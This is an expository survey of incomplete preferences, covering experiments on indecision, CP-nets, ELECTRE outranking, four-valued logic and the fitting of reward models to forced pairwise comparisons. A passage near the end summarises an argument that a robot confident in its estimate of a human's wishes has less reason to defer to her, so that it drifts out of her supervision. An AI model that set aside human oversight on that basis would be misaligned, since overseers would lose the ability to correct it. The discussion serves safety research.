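Both labels are open to question. Someone with complete preferences can also contradict herself by making a mistake or changing her mind. Most of the contradictions were small, and reducing every budget by 3.6 per cent would remove those of the median person. The longer cycles need not indicate intransitive preferences either, since the tenant's transitive but incomplete preferences also allow a cycle among A+, A and B.

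A more reliable comparison is with a similar experiment in which 168 other people knew the probability of every account paying out. The median number of contradictory pairs was again four. Like Nielsen and Rigotti's results, this suggests that unknown probabilities are not the main cause of the contradictions.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What counted as indecision | Share of people |
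|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | answering "I do not know" | about 10% |
| Study with several choices per menu | incomplete preferences fitted best | 22% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | paying to postpone at least once | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | reporting indecision at least once | 39% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | randomising more than once | about 50% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | marking a comparison as unsure | 87% |
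| Dembo and colleagues | making contradictory choices | 87% |

The highest figures come from measures that cost people nothing or that count mistakes as indecision. The similar figures of 35 and 39 per cent reflect different behaviour. People who postponed choosing a headset did so on nearly half of their menus, while people who reported indecision about gambles did so on about 7 per cent of their questions. Headsets may be harder to compare because they differ in more ways than gambles with two payoffs do, and postponing also saves effort.

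Most figures in the table count anyone who showed indecision once or twice, so the shares would probably rise if participants answered more questions. The share of comparisons affected doesn't depend on the number of questions in this way. In the non-forced version of Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people reported a tie or indecision in about 7 per cent of comparisons between different gambles. The forced version recorded a strict preference for those pairs too.

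## Recording preferences when comparisons are denied, missing or contested

A forced answer can put a preference on record that the person does not have. Someone who reads a record later can make a similar mistake by filling in the pairs it leaves out. Suppose a letting agent has three notes about the tenant:

- She prefers A+ to A.
- She prefers A to D.
- She does not prefer A+ to B.

Her strict preferences are transitive and never run in both directions, so we can settle more than three claims from the notes. The four flats form 12 ordered pairs, which fall into three groups.

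| What the notes imply about X ≻ Y | Pairs |
|---|---|
| it is true | A+ ≻ A, A ≻ D, A+ ≻ D |
| it is false | A ≻ A+, D ≻ A, D ≻ A+, A+ ≻ B, A ≻ B, D ≻ B |
| neither | B ≻ A+, B ≻ A, B ≻ D |

A ≻ B is false because, together with A+ ≻ A, it would give A+ ≻ B, which the third note rules out. D ≻ B is false for the same reason. But the notes would fit either a tenant who likes B best of the four or one who prefers B to none of the others.

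Computer scientists distinguish two ways of reading such a record. The closed-world assumption treats any claim that does not follow from the record as false, while the open-world assumption leaves it undecided. People can read a railway timetable in the closed-world way, since a train that is not on it presumably doesn't run. If the agent reads his notes that way, he will correctly conclude that the tenant does not prefer B to A or A+, but wrongly conclude that she does not prefer B to D. The closed-world reading is safe only if he wrote down every preference she has. Even then, a missing entry shows only that she lacks that preference, not that she has the opposite one or is indifferent.

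### Two ways to fill a gap

Now suppose the agent has a full list of her six strict preferences among the five flats. If he infers the converse of every preference missing from the list, he contradicts himself. Neither A ≻ B nor B ≻ A is on the list, so he concludes that she prefers each flat to the other. The same happens with A and C, A+ and B, and B and C.

A computer program can hide this contradiction by looking up each pair only once. If it looks for A ≻ B and finds nothing, it stores B ≻ A. If it looks for B ≻ A first and finds nothing, it stores A ≻ B. Her recorded preference then depends on the order in which the program checks the flats.

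If every gap is read as a tie, B ties with both A+ and A, although A+ ≻ A is on the list. The same thing happened with Savage's relation. These ties can cause errors in a simple sorting program that compares neighbours, swaps them if the tenant prefers the second, and stops when a full pass produces no swap. If the flats start in the order A, B, A+, the program compares A with B and then B with A+, finds two ties and stops. It leaves A ahead of A+ because it never compares them.

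### A network built from two statements

Few people could list their preferences pair by pair. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 kinds of flat, which form more than half a million pairs. People find it easier to make general statements, such as "I prefer a quiet flat to a noisy one, other things equal". *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant that it would be better than a square table of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

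A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores such statements. Each feature has a table that ranks its values, and arrows lead to it from any other features on which that ranking depends. Suppose the tenant says only that she prefers quiet to noisy and near to far, other things being equal. Her network has two features and no arrows. The two features give four kinds of flat, which form six pairs, and her statements imply a preference in five of them.

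| Comparison | Why it follows |
|---|---|
| quiet and near ≻ noisy and near | quiet over noisy |
| quiet and far ≻ noisy and far | quiet over noisy |
| quiet and near ≻ quiet and far | near over far |
| noisy and near ≻ noisy and far | near over far |
| quiet and near ≻ noisy and far | transitivity |

The sixth pair compares a quiet, far option with a noisy, near one. The two differ in both features, so neither statement applies, and no chain of the other comparisons connects them. Boutilier and colleagues point out that statements of this kind do not specify trade-offs. If A is quiet and far, B noisy and near, and D noisy and far, the network ranks A and B above D but does not rank A and B against each other. It cannot rank A+ above A, because both count as quiet and far.

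An arrow in a preference network can commit the speaker to more than they intended. In one example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, but wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These preferences rank all four dinners, from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, vegetable soup with white. The second and third dinners have the same wine, so the preference for fish soup decides their order. The ranking implies that the diner would rather have the wrong wine than the wrong soup, although the diner never compared the two. In general, the feature at the start of an arrow takes priority over the feature at its end. An analyst who builds such a network should check that the speaker accepts these priorities.

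Entering a tie is riskier than leaving a gap. Suppose someone says she doesn't mind whether she lives in the centre or in a suburb. In the centre, she would rather not have a parking space, but in a suburb she would rather have one. If an analyst records centre and suburb as a tie, other things equal, the tie has to hold both with parking and without it. This gives:

centre without parking ≻ centre with parking ∼ suburb with parking ≻ suburb without parking ∼ centre without parking.

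A flat in the centre without parking would then be better than itself, so no ranking fits the network. Boutilier and colleagues use an abstract example with the same structure to warn against recording ties carelessly. The analyst could have avoided the contradiction by leaving the two locations unranked.

### What must rank higher and what may

Leaving ties aside, two rankings of the four kinds of flat fit the tenant's statements. Both put the quiet, near flat first and the noisy, far flat last. They differ only in the order of the quiet, far flat and the noisy, near flat.

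We can therefore ask whether one option ranks above another in every ranking that fits, or in at least one. Researchers call the first question a dominance query. According to *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017), the answer is yes exactly when we can get from the worse option to the better one by a series of improvements that each change one feature. The second question is related to what *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) calls an ordering query, a request for any order that fits the network.

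| X and Y | Must X rank above Y? | May X rank above Y? | Must Y rank above X? | May Y rank above X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet and near, noisy and far | yes | yes | no | no |
| quiet and far, noisy and near | no | yes | no | yes |
| noisy and far, quiet and far | no | no | yes | yes |

As with sets of utility functions, denying that X must rank above Y shows only that Y may rank above X, not that it must.

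Dominance queries are the hardest of the standard questions about CP-nets for a computer to answer. Even for some fairly simple networks of yes-or-no features, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A property website might reasonably settle for one order that fits the tenant's stated preferences. But if that order puts noisy, near flats above quiet, far ones, visitors should not infer that the tenant prefers the noisy, near flats.

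*Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives* (Huelsman, 2024) considers options with missing details, such as used cameras with incomplete online listings. One option possibly dominates another if some way of filling in the details makes it strictly better, and necessarily dominates it if every way does. Huelsman shows that when preferences rank every two options without ties, X necessarily dominates Y if Y does not possibly dominate X.

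The tenant's preferences do not follow this rule. Suppose a flat scores 5 for quiet, but its advertisement omits the location. D scores only 2 for quiet, so it cannot beat this flat. But this flat does not necessarily beat D, because it might score 1 for closeness, and then she could not rank the two.

### Language models and missing comparisons

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether language models notice when a list of preferences leaves a question open. They gave lists to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model OSS-120B. Some questions had answers that followed from the list. For the others, the only correct response was that the list did not settle the matter.

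The models did much worse on the open questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list and largest when all the information was there but no comparison followed from it. Accepting answers that stated an assumption hardly changed the result.

Some questions gave a set of comparisons and asked whether one item ranked above another. As with a dominance query, the answer depends on whether a chain of comparisons links the two. Where no chain existed, Claude and Gemini either rejected the question as badly specified or improvised rules, such as counting how many other items each one beats. On the tenant's list, that rule would put A+ above B because A+ beats three flats and B beats one, even though two of those three, A and C, are identical to each other and almost identical to A+. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake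 of searching too little and calling some pairs incomparable when a chain linked them.

Other questions compared two bundles of items, neither of which was better item by item. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other bundle had 20. Letting the models write programs eliminated errors caused by long lists, but their answers to open questions about bundles were always wrong because they wrote their assumption into the program. Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice answer helped on some tasks. On the questions about chains, it helped Gemini but led Claude to choose that answer even when a chain existed.

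Newer models have replaced these four, so the scores may be out of date. The study also calls two items incomparable whenever no chain links them, which is accurate only if the list contains all of the person's preferences. Otherwise, she may have a preference between them that nobody recorded.

### Majorities and vetoes

A comparison can also be missing because the considerations conflict. In 1968 Bernard Roy introduced a method for such cases, which became the basis of a family of decision-aiding methods called ELECTRE. Tsoukiàs, Perny and Vincke, in *From Concordance / Discordance to the Modelling of Positive and Negative Reasons*, explain it. One option outranks another, meaning that the analyst counts it as at least as good, if it passes two tests:

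- Concordance: the criteria on which it is at least as good have enough weight between them.
- Non-discordance: there is no criterion on which it is worse by more than a set amount, the veto threshold.

Let the weights wⱼ add up to 1, let gⱼ(X) be X's score on criterion j, and let vⱼ be the veto threshold for that criterion. If γ is the support required, then X ≽ Y holds if and only if

- the sum of wⱼ over all criteria with gⱼ(X) ≥ gⱼ(Y) is at least γ, and
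- gⱼ(Y) − gⱼ(X) is not greater than vⱼ on any criterion.

The tenant's dominance rule is the special case in which γ is 1, so that every criterion has to agree.

The weights work like votes, not rates of exchange. Suppose three criteria have weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. If γ is 0.7, the first two together have enough weight to establish a claim, but no other pair does. If γ is 0.6, the first and third do too. Changing γ can therefore change which groups of criteria are sufficient, even if the weights stay the same.

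Tsoukiàs and colleagues describe two applicants for a management course. The first has better grades in almost everything but a very bad one in management science, in which the second is excellent. Suppose they are marked out of 20 in five equally weighted subjects. The first applicant, X, gets 4 in management science and 15 in each of the others, while the second, Y, gets 18 in management science and 12 in the rest. Support of 0.6 is enough, and a shortfall of more than 8 marks is a veto.

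| Claim | Support | Largest shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ≽ Y | 0.8 | 14, in management | fails because of the veto |
| Y ≽ X | 0.2 | 3, in each other subject | fails for lack of support |

Neither applicant outranks the other, so they are incomparable. Some teachers would likewise not call the first applicant better, nor would they call two such different people equally good.

An outranking relation is always reflexive but need not be complete or transitive, so analysts apply a second procedure to turn it into an order. Tsoukiàs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which procedure belongs with which version of the two tests. An applicant may rank first because of the second procedure and not because of the grades. The problem is worse when criteria come in several layers. If the analyst keeps the gaps in the relation at every layer, almost no comparisons may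 remain at the end, but filling them each time adds a bias of unknown size.

### Reasons for and reasons against

The two tests have four possible results, but outranking reduces them to yes or no, which loses information. For example, suppose quiet and closeness each have a weight of one half when comparing flats A and B. Each flat then has support of 0.5 against the other, and each is 5 points worse on one criterion. Because the two flats mirror each other, A ≽ B and B ≽ A either both hold or both fail, whatever thresholds are chosen.

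| Support required | Veto if worse by more than | Enough support? | Veto? | Verdict on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | yes | no | equally good |
| 0.5 | 4 | yes | yes | incomparable |
| 0.6 | 6 | no | no | incomparable |
| 0.6 | 4 | no | yes | incomparable |

Outranking gives the same result for the second and third rows, although there are strong reasons on both sides in the second and not enough reasons on either side in the third.

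Tsoukiàs and Vincke, in *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, keep these cases apart with a four-valued logic. The values come from the logician Nuel Belnap, who proposed them in the 1970s for a computer that answers questions from a database and may have received conflicting information. For the claim "A is at least as good as B", they are:

- true, if there are reasons for the claim and none against it
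- false, if there are reasons against it and none for it
- unknown, if there are no reasons either way
- contradictory, if there are reasons both for and against it.

Öztürk and Tsoukiàs, in *Modelling uncertain positive and negative reasons in decision aiding*, illustrate the values with a parliament of 100 members, who may abstain. A law on an ethical question needs at least 51 votes, and 33 votes against are enough to block it.

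| Votes for | Votes against | Value of "the law should pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | true |
| 48 | 40 | false |
| 60 | 40 | contradictory |
| 41 | 25 | unknown |

The law passes only in the first case. If the result is contradictory, its supporters should negotiate with opponents, and if it is unknown, they should win over those who abstained.

### Three kinds of "not"

In ordinary logic, a claim without enough reasons in its favour is false, so there is only one negation. Tsoukiàs points out in *A first order, four-valued, weakly paraconsistent logic* that the usual definitions of preference, indifference and incomparability rest on the same assumption. When an analyst records the reasons for and against a claim separately, "not" can mean three things.

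| Value of the claim | Strong negation | Complement | Weak negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | contradictory |
| contradictory | contradictory | unknown | true |
| unknown | unknown | contradictory | false |
| false | true | true | unknown |

Strong negation swaps the reasons for a claim with the reasons against it. It is the natural reading of "A is not at least as good as B" when someone has grounds for saying so. If nobody knows anything about A and B, then "A is at least as good as B" and its strong negation are both unknown.

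For the complement of A ≽ B, the absence of reasons counts as a reason. If the record contains nothing in favour of A ≽ B, that counts in favour of the complement, and if it contains nothing against A ≽ B, that counts against the complement. This resembles the closed-world reading of a list, in which anything not listed is taken to be false. When the record contains nothing about A and B, there are reasons both for and against the complement, so it is contradictory.

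Weak negation leaves the reasons for a claim unchanged, but adds a reason against it if there were none and removes any that existed. Tsoukiàs reads it as "perhaps not", which suits a true claim, since it becomes contested, but is strange for an unknown claim, which becomes false. Weak negation is more useful for constructing other operators, because applying weak and strong negation alternately, twice each, produces the complement.

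None of the three reverses the order of A and B, so the analyst must also collect reasons for and against the claim that B is at least as good as A. Each of the two claims has four possible values, which makes 16 combinations. If we count mirror images such as "A preferred" and "B preferred" once, there are ten relations, compared with three in ordinary logic. Three of the ten are the familiar relations of strict preference, indifference and incomparability, in which each claim is either true or false, and the other seven describe hesitation.

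| One claim | The other claim | Number of relations | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown or contradictory | 2 | strict preference or indifference |
| false | unknown or contradictory | 2 | strict preference or incomparability |
| unknown or contradictory | unknown or contradictory | 3 | any of the four cases |

The two applicants belong in the bottom row. "X is at least as good as Y" is contradictory, because it has both a majority for it and a veto against it, and "Y is at least as good as X" is unknown, because it has neither. The second claim is unknown even though four subjects out of five favour X, because only a veto counts as a reason against a claim here. An analyst could also count a large opposing majority.

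Hesitation can also occur on a single scale. Since the 1970s, some models of preference have added a second threshold to Luce's idea of a smallest difference that matters. *Double threshold orders*, by Tsoukiàs and Vincke, uses the four-valued logic to describe the zone between the two thresholds. Suppose a tenant who cares only about quiet ignores differences of less than 1 point, has a clear preference when the difference exceeds 3, and hesitates in between. If one flat is 2 points quieter than another, the claim that the quieter flat is at least as good is true. The claim that the noisier flat is at least as good is contradictory, because the difference is large enough to raise a doubt about it but too small to remove all support for it. Ordinary logic cannot represent this middle zone, since a single relation of "at least as good as" can define only preference, indifference and incomparability.

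Sharp thresholds make small differences decisive, as when a shortfall of 8 marks has no effect and one of 9 is a veto. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs therefore also allow degrees. If the reasons for a claim have strength *p* and the reasons against it have strength *n*, both between 0 and 1, the claim is

- true to degree min(*p*, 1 − *n*)
- contradictory to degree max(*p* + *n* − 1, 0)
- unknown to degree max(1 − *p* − *n*, 0)
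- false to degree min(1 − *p*, *n*).

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 0.6, the degrees are 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. They always add up to 1, and at least one of the contradictory and unknown degrees is always 0. Using degrees softens the effect of arbitrary thresholds, but the analyst still has to judge how strong the reasons are.

The four values are most useful when several people's records look the same. Suppose a letting agent has no preference on file between flats A and B for three households. The first is the tenant, whose rule gives her a definite reason to deny A ≽ B and an equally definite reason to deny B ≽ A. Both claims are false, and more questions will not change her answer. The second is a new client whom nobody has asked, so both claims are unknown and the agent should ask. The third is a couple, one of whom strictly prefers A and the other B. Both claims are contradictory, and the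 couple have to settle the disagreement themselves.

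## Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons

A company that trains a language model needs to know what people prefer among millions of possible answers, so it collects many choices between pairs of answers and fits a statistical model to them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the usual procedure. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person says which is better. She has to pick one even if she cannot rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

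Pairwise comparisons also have uses outside language models. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists studies that used them to learn how people would allocate donated kidneys or share food among food banks.

### One score per option

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard statistical model in 1952. It gives every option X a score v(X), and the chance that a person picks X over Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

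P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(X) − v(Y))).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising a loss, the sum of −log P over those choices.

Scoring the options assumes completeness before anyone has answered a question. Like a single utility function, the scores rank every pair, so no two options can be incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes this point about any single reward function. If A and A+ each have the same score as B, they must have the same score as each other, and the model predicts that the tenant will pick A as often as A+.

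### Fitting the tenant's answers

Suppose the tenant answers 100 forced questions about each pair among A, A+ and B. She cannot rank B against A or A+, so she picks B half the time in those pairs. Between A+ and A, she picks A+ 95 times and mistakenly picks A 5 times.

In the best fit, each flat's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A+ won 145 comparisons (50 against B and 95 against A), B won 100 and A won 55. B won exactly half of its 200 comparisons, so its score must be as far below A+ as it is above A. Call this distance *d*, and write σ(*d*) for the chance of winning with a lead of *d*. The wins of A+ then give

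σ(*d*) + σ(2*d*) = 1.45.

The solution is *d* ≈ 0.66, where σ(*d*) ≈ 0.66 and σ(2*d*) ≈ 0.79.

| Comparison | Her answers | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |

The model has added two preferences that she never expressed and weakened the only one she has. Asking more questions would not help if each pair's share of the questions and the percentages of her answers stayed the same, because the equation would not change. But with ten times as many questions about A+ and A, and the same percentages, the model would predict that A+ beats B 78 per cent of the time. The strength of her supposed preference for A+ over B therefore depends on how often the interviewer asked about a different pair.

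These errors matter when a system acts on the scores. Moving from A to B raises the score half as much as moving from A to A+, so a system that maximises the score would use resources to move her from A to B, although she does not prefer B to A.

### Discarding undecided pairs

When people may say that they are undecided, researchers most often discard those answers as errors, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), which cites 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. When people said that two options were equally good, Christiano and colleagues instead gave each option half a win. For the tenant, this has the same effect as forced answers that split 50/50, so the best fit would again put B between A+ and A.

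Discarding comparisons can produce much the same ranking. Suppose the tenant also compares A, A+ and B with D, and picks the better flat 95 per cent of the time. An analyst discards every comparison of B with A or A+ and fits the model to equal numbers of answers on the other four pairs. With D's score set to 0, the best fit gives A a score of 2.31, B 2.94 and A+ 4.62. The model then predicts that the tenant will choose A+ over B 84 per cent of the time and B over A 65 per cent of the time. It can rank these pairs without any direct comparisons of them because all three flats have scores relative to D.

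### Models with ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow a third answer. In 1967 Pejaver Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold for differences too small for a judge to perceive. If the threshold is *t* and X leads Y by *g*, the chance of picking X is σ(*g* − *t*), the chance of picking Y is σ(−*g* − *t*), and the rest is the chance of a tie. In 1970 Roger Davidson made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two preferences. The three answers then have probabilities in the ratio

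e^(*g*/2) : e^(−*g*/2) : ν,

where a larger ν makes ties more common. With ν = 2, a tie has a 50 per cent chance when the scores are equal and a 21 per cent chance when they differ by 4.

According to Drago and colleagues, Jinghong Chen and colleagues applied both of these models in 2025 to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on tied pairs makes the standard version perform worse, but the extended versions can include ties without this drop in performance.

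Both models treat ties and conflict alike. In each, a tie is the most likely answer only when the scores differ by less than a fixed amount, so the most likely answers follow the same pattern as Luce's threshold. Like that threshold, the models can accommodate A, A+ and B, but not all three together with A++ = (10, 3).

### Conflict and indifference as separate states

Flanigan and Si distinguish the two kinds of indecision by counting the considerations on each side. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent because nothing important favours either, whereas someone choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides.

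In their model, a person has several priorities with weights that add up to 1. For options X and Y, let *s*⁺ be the weighted sum of X's advantages and *s*⁻ the weighted sum of Y's. With two thresholds, *r* and *k*, the person is

- indifferent if *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is less than *r*
- conflicted if *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is at least *r*, but the difference between *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ is less than *k* times their sum
- otherwise in favour of the option with the larger sum.

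If both thresholds are zero, indecision is impossible. Flanigan and Si prove that if each priority can also be used to judge every case separately from the others, their model is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model or a close relative.

We can apply the model to the flats by giving quiet and closeness a weight of one half each, dividing the differences in score by 10, and setting *r* to 0.04 and *k* to 0.4.

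| X and Y | *s*⁺ | *s*⁻ | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 0 | indifference |
| A+ and A | 0.05 | 0 | preference for A+ |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 | conflict |
| A+ and B | 0.3 | 0.25 | conflict |

When *k* is 0.4, the tenant prefers one flat only if its advantages are at least 7/3 times those of the other. This is the same as requiring every weight on quiet between 0.3 and 0.7 to give the same ranking, as the more flexible tenant did earlier.

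In one set of simulations, Flanigan and Si set the threshold *r* at 0.25. At that value, the model would classify the tenant as indifferent between A+ and A, although A+ is clearly better. Indifference here means that little is at stake, so several such improvements can add up to a strict preference, as with the grains of sugar. The small-improvement test therefore works only if the improvement is large enough to pass the threshold.

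### Simulations of forced answers

Flanigan and Si simulated a program that learns how much weight a person gives to each of five features of the candidates for a benefit. The program is given the candidates' features but not the person's weights. It asks which of two candidates should receive the benefit, updates its estimate of the weights, and selects the most informative of 50 random questions to ask next. Flanigan and Si repeated each test with 40 random sets of true weights.

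In the first tests, the simulated people had to choose, both thresholds were 0.25, and the program assumed the Bradley–Terry model. People with a preference answered as that model predicts. Undecided people tossed a coin, followed the most important feature that could settle the matter, or picked the candidate most like themselves.

| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
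|---|---|---|
| tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| followed their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the value lost by following the learned weights, as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest possible loss in a single decision, as a share of the largest possible gap.

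The learned weights were much less accurate than you would expect from the average losses, with errors between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. When undecided people followed their most important feature, the program gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. When they favoured people like themselves, the learned weights shifted towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs. Forced answers may therefore be good enough for routine decisions, but they are a poor basis for claims about what someone values.

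### Simulations of reported indecision

In the second set of tests, some of the simulated people could report that they were undecided. The table gives the results with both thresholds at 0.4. The largest possible error in the weights is 2.

| Answers and how the program used them | Error in weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| forced answers that fit Bradley–Terry perfectly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
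| "undecided" allowed but discarded | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| "undecided" allowed and used | 0.014 | 0.03% |

With both thresholds at 0.6, discarding the reports was even worse. The error after 100 questions was 0.62, compared with 0.012 for the program that used them.

A report of being torn between two options can limit a person's weight on an attribute from both above and below, while a forced choice suggests a limit on only one side. Suppose a program knows that *k* is 0.4 and wants to learn the tenant's weight on quiet. If she picks flat A over flat B when forced, her weight is probably above 0.5. If she says that she is torn between them, it must be between 0.3 and 0.7, barring errors in her answer. If she is also torn between A and a flat scoring (3, 5), it must be below 0.48.

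Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed how fast the program learned, so a single "undecided" button would have worked nearly as well. Someone who acts on the answers may still need the distinction, because a small bonus should settle a choice between two equally good flats but may not settle a conflict.

The size of the gains depends on favourable conditions. The simulated people followed the same model that the program used to interpret their answers, and they never misjudged whether they were indifferent. The program also chose its own questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may overuse "undecided" to save effort, and that the benefit may be smaller when the questions are random. In the tests with the most indecision, the program that received ideal forced answers did better than those that used reports of indecision, though people who are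 so often undecided seem unlikely to give ideal forced answers.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, and eight did so in two or more decisions. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." These signs show that the decisions were difficult, but someone can find a decision painful and still have a clear preference.

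An "undecided" button may not be enough when the answer depends on other decisions. Suppose a rule allocates two identical goods between two people, and someone wants each person to get one. She cannot say who should get the first good until she knows who will get the second. Flanigan and Si prove that forced comparisons of single cases cannot reveal such a priority. In their example, a person cares almost entirely about equality and very slightly about favouring her family. The fitted model captures only the concern for family, so it recommends giving both goods to her relative.

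### Four labels and several rewards

Flanigan and Si's program starts with a list of priorities and learns their weights. Drago and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the program is given the number of objectives but not the objectives themselves. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An expert compares two runs of the program, such as two drives by a self-driving car, and labels the pair "first preferred", "second preferred", "indifferent" or "incomparable".

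Each run has several values, one for each objective, much like an option with a set of utility functions. Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be the differences between the two runs on each objective. Drago and colleagues require that

- a preference is the likeliest label when one run is far better on every objective
- indifference is the likeliest when the runs are equal on every objective
- incomparability is the likeliest when each run is far better on some objectives.

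They propose a model that gives each label a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score.

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| first preferred | half the sum of the differences |
| second preferred | minus half the sum of the differences |
| indifferent | α |
| incomparable | γ × spread of the differences + β |

The spread measures how far the differences are from their average. With two objectives, it is the distance between δ₁ and δ₂ divided by the square root of 2. The expert's readiness to use the last two labels determines α and β, and her sensitivity to conflict determines γ. With a single objective and no incomparability, the model becomes Davidson's tie model. If indifference is also removed, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

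For the flats, let each point of quiet or closeness be worth 4 units, and set α at 1, β at 0 and γ at about 0.283. The score for incomparability is then 0.2 times the distance between δ₁ and δ₂.

| Pair | First preferred | Second preferred | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| A+ and A | 59% | 1% | 22% | 18% |
| A+ and B | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

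With this value of γ, a preference scores higher than incomparability when one flat's advantages are more than 7/3 times the other's. The boundary between preference and conflict is therefore the same as in Flanigan and Si's model with equal weights and *k* = 0.4.

### Why no suitable model has a convex loss

The loss for a label is again −log of its probability. A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards. If a convex loss has a point where every small change makes the loss larger, no lower point exists elsewhere. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between scores. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a loss that is convex in the differences for all four labels.

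To see why, suppose there are two objectives, and the first run is better by *x* on one and worse by *x* on the other, where *x* can be any real number. Suppose also that the losses for all four labels are convex. A convex curve that starts to rise keeps rising without limit, so a convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat throughout.

1. Incomparability must be the likeliest of the four labels at both ends, so its probability there is above one quarter. Its loss levels off at both ends, and its probability must therefore be the same number *p* everywhere.
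2. At *x* = 0, indifference must be the likeliest label, so its probability is above *p*. It follows that *p* is below one half.
3. Suppose the probability of indifference stayed above zero as *x* grew. Its loss would level off and so could never rise, which means that its probability could never fall. It would still be above *p* at the far end, where incomparability must be likelier. The probability of indifference must therefore fall to zero, and the same argument applies at the other end.
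4. At each end, the two preference labels then share the remaining probability, 1 − *p*. Neither can exceed *p*, so each has at least 1 − 2*p*, which is above zero. Their losses also level off at both ends, so their probabilities are constant.
5. Since three of the probabilities are constant, the fourth must be too. The probability of indifference is zero at the ends, so it is zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

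As a result, a computer may settle on a fit that is not the best. Drago and colleagues' upper bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and does not shrink as the expert labels more pairs. For two objectives, they show how to find the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three objectives open. The result matters less for language models, because their reward models are neural networks, whose losses are already non-convex.

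A second difficulty is that even unlimited labels determine the sum of the values but not each value. With two objectives and a fixed γ, a program can recover both objectives, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same labels. A policy that maximises the sum is still safe to learn, but one that favours some objectives over others may be optimal only for objectives the expert does not have.

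The model also has trouble with many objectives because it measures conflict by spread. A run that is much better on one objective and equal on the others has a large spread, even though it is worse on none. With two or three objectives, a suitable γ keeps preference more likely than incomparability in such cases. With four or more, no value of γ can do this while also meeting the original requirements.

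### Is forced data flawed from the start?

Benavoli and colleagues argue that people who must choose between incomparable options may pick differently on different occasions, and that a system that assumes complete preferences will then treat them as irrational. They connect this to a model in which a robot can act, do nothing or let a human decide. If the human is not fully rational, the robot remains under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants. A robot that treats her indecision as error, and is confident in its estimate of what she wants, has less reason to let her decide.

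The tenant's answers suggest a more limited criticism. Her forced choices contained evidence of incomparability, because she picked A+ over A 95 per cent of the time but treated both alike when the alternative was B. This evidence was lost because the Bradley–Terry model was fitted only to the number of wins. An analyst who compared the model's prediction of 79 per cent with the actual 95 per cent would have noticed that something was wrong. But that comparison requires many answers from the same person about the same pairs, which developers seldom collect.

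Developers usually pool single answers from many people. An even split between A and B could then mean that everyone is indifferent, that everyone is torn, or that half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. With forced answers, developers cannot tell these cases apart unless they also ask people how sure they are or ask them the same questions again.

The case for forced choice is partly practical. A single score is easy to fit, and Drago and colleagues' results show how much harder things become with several scores. A language model also has to give some answer, and a hospital has to give a kidney to someone. In the example, the score ranks A+ first, and the tenant could reasonably take that flat. But someone who has to choose an option does not have to record a preference for it. A hospital can pick one of two patients without training a system to treat the other as less deserving in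 every later case.

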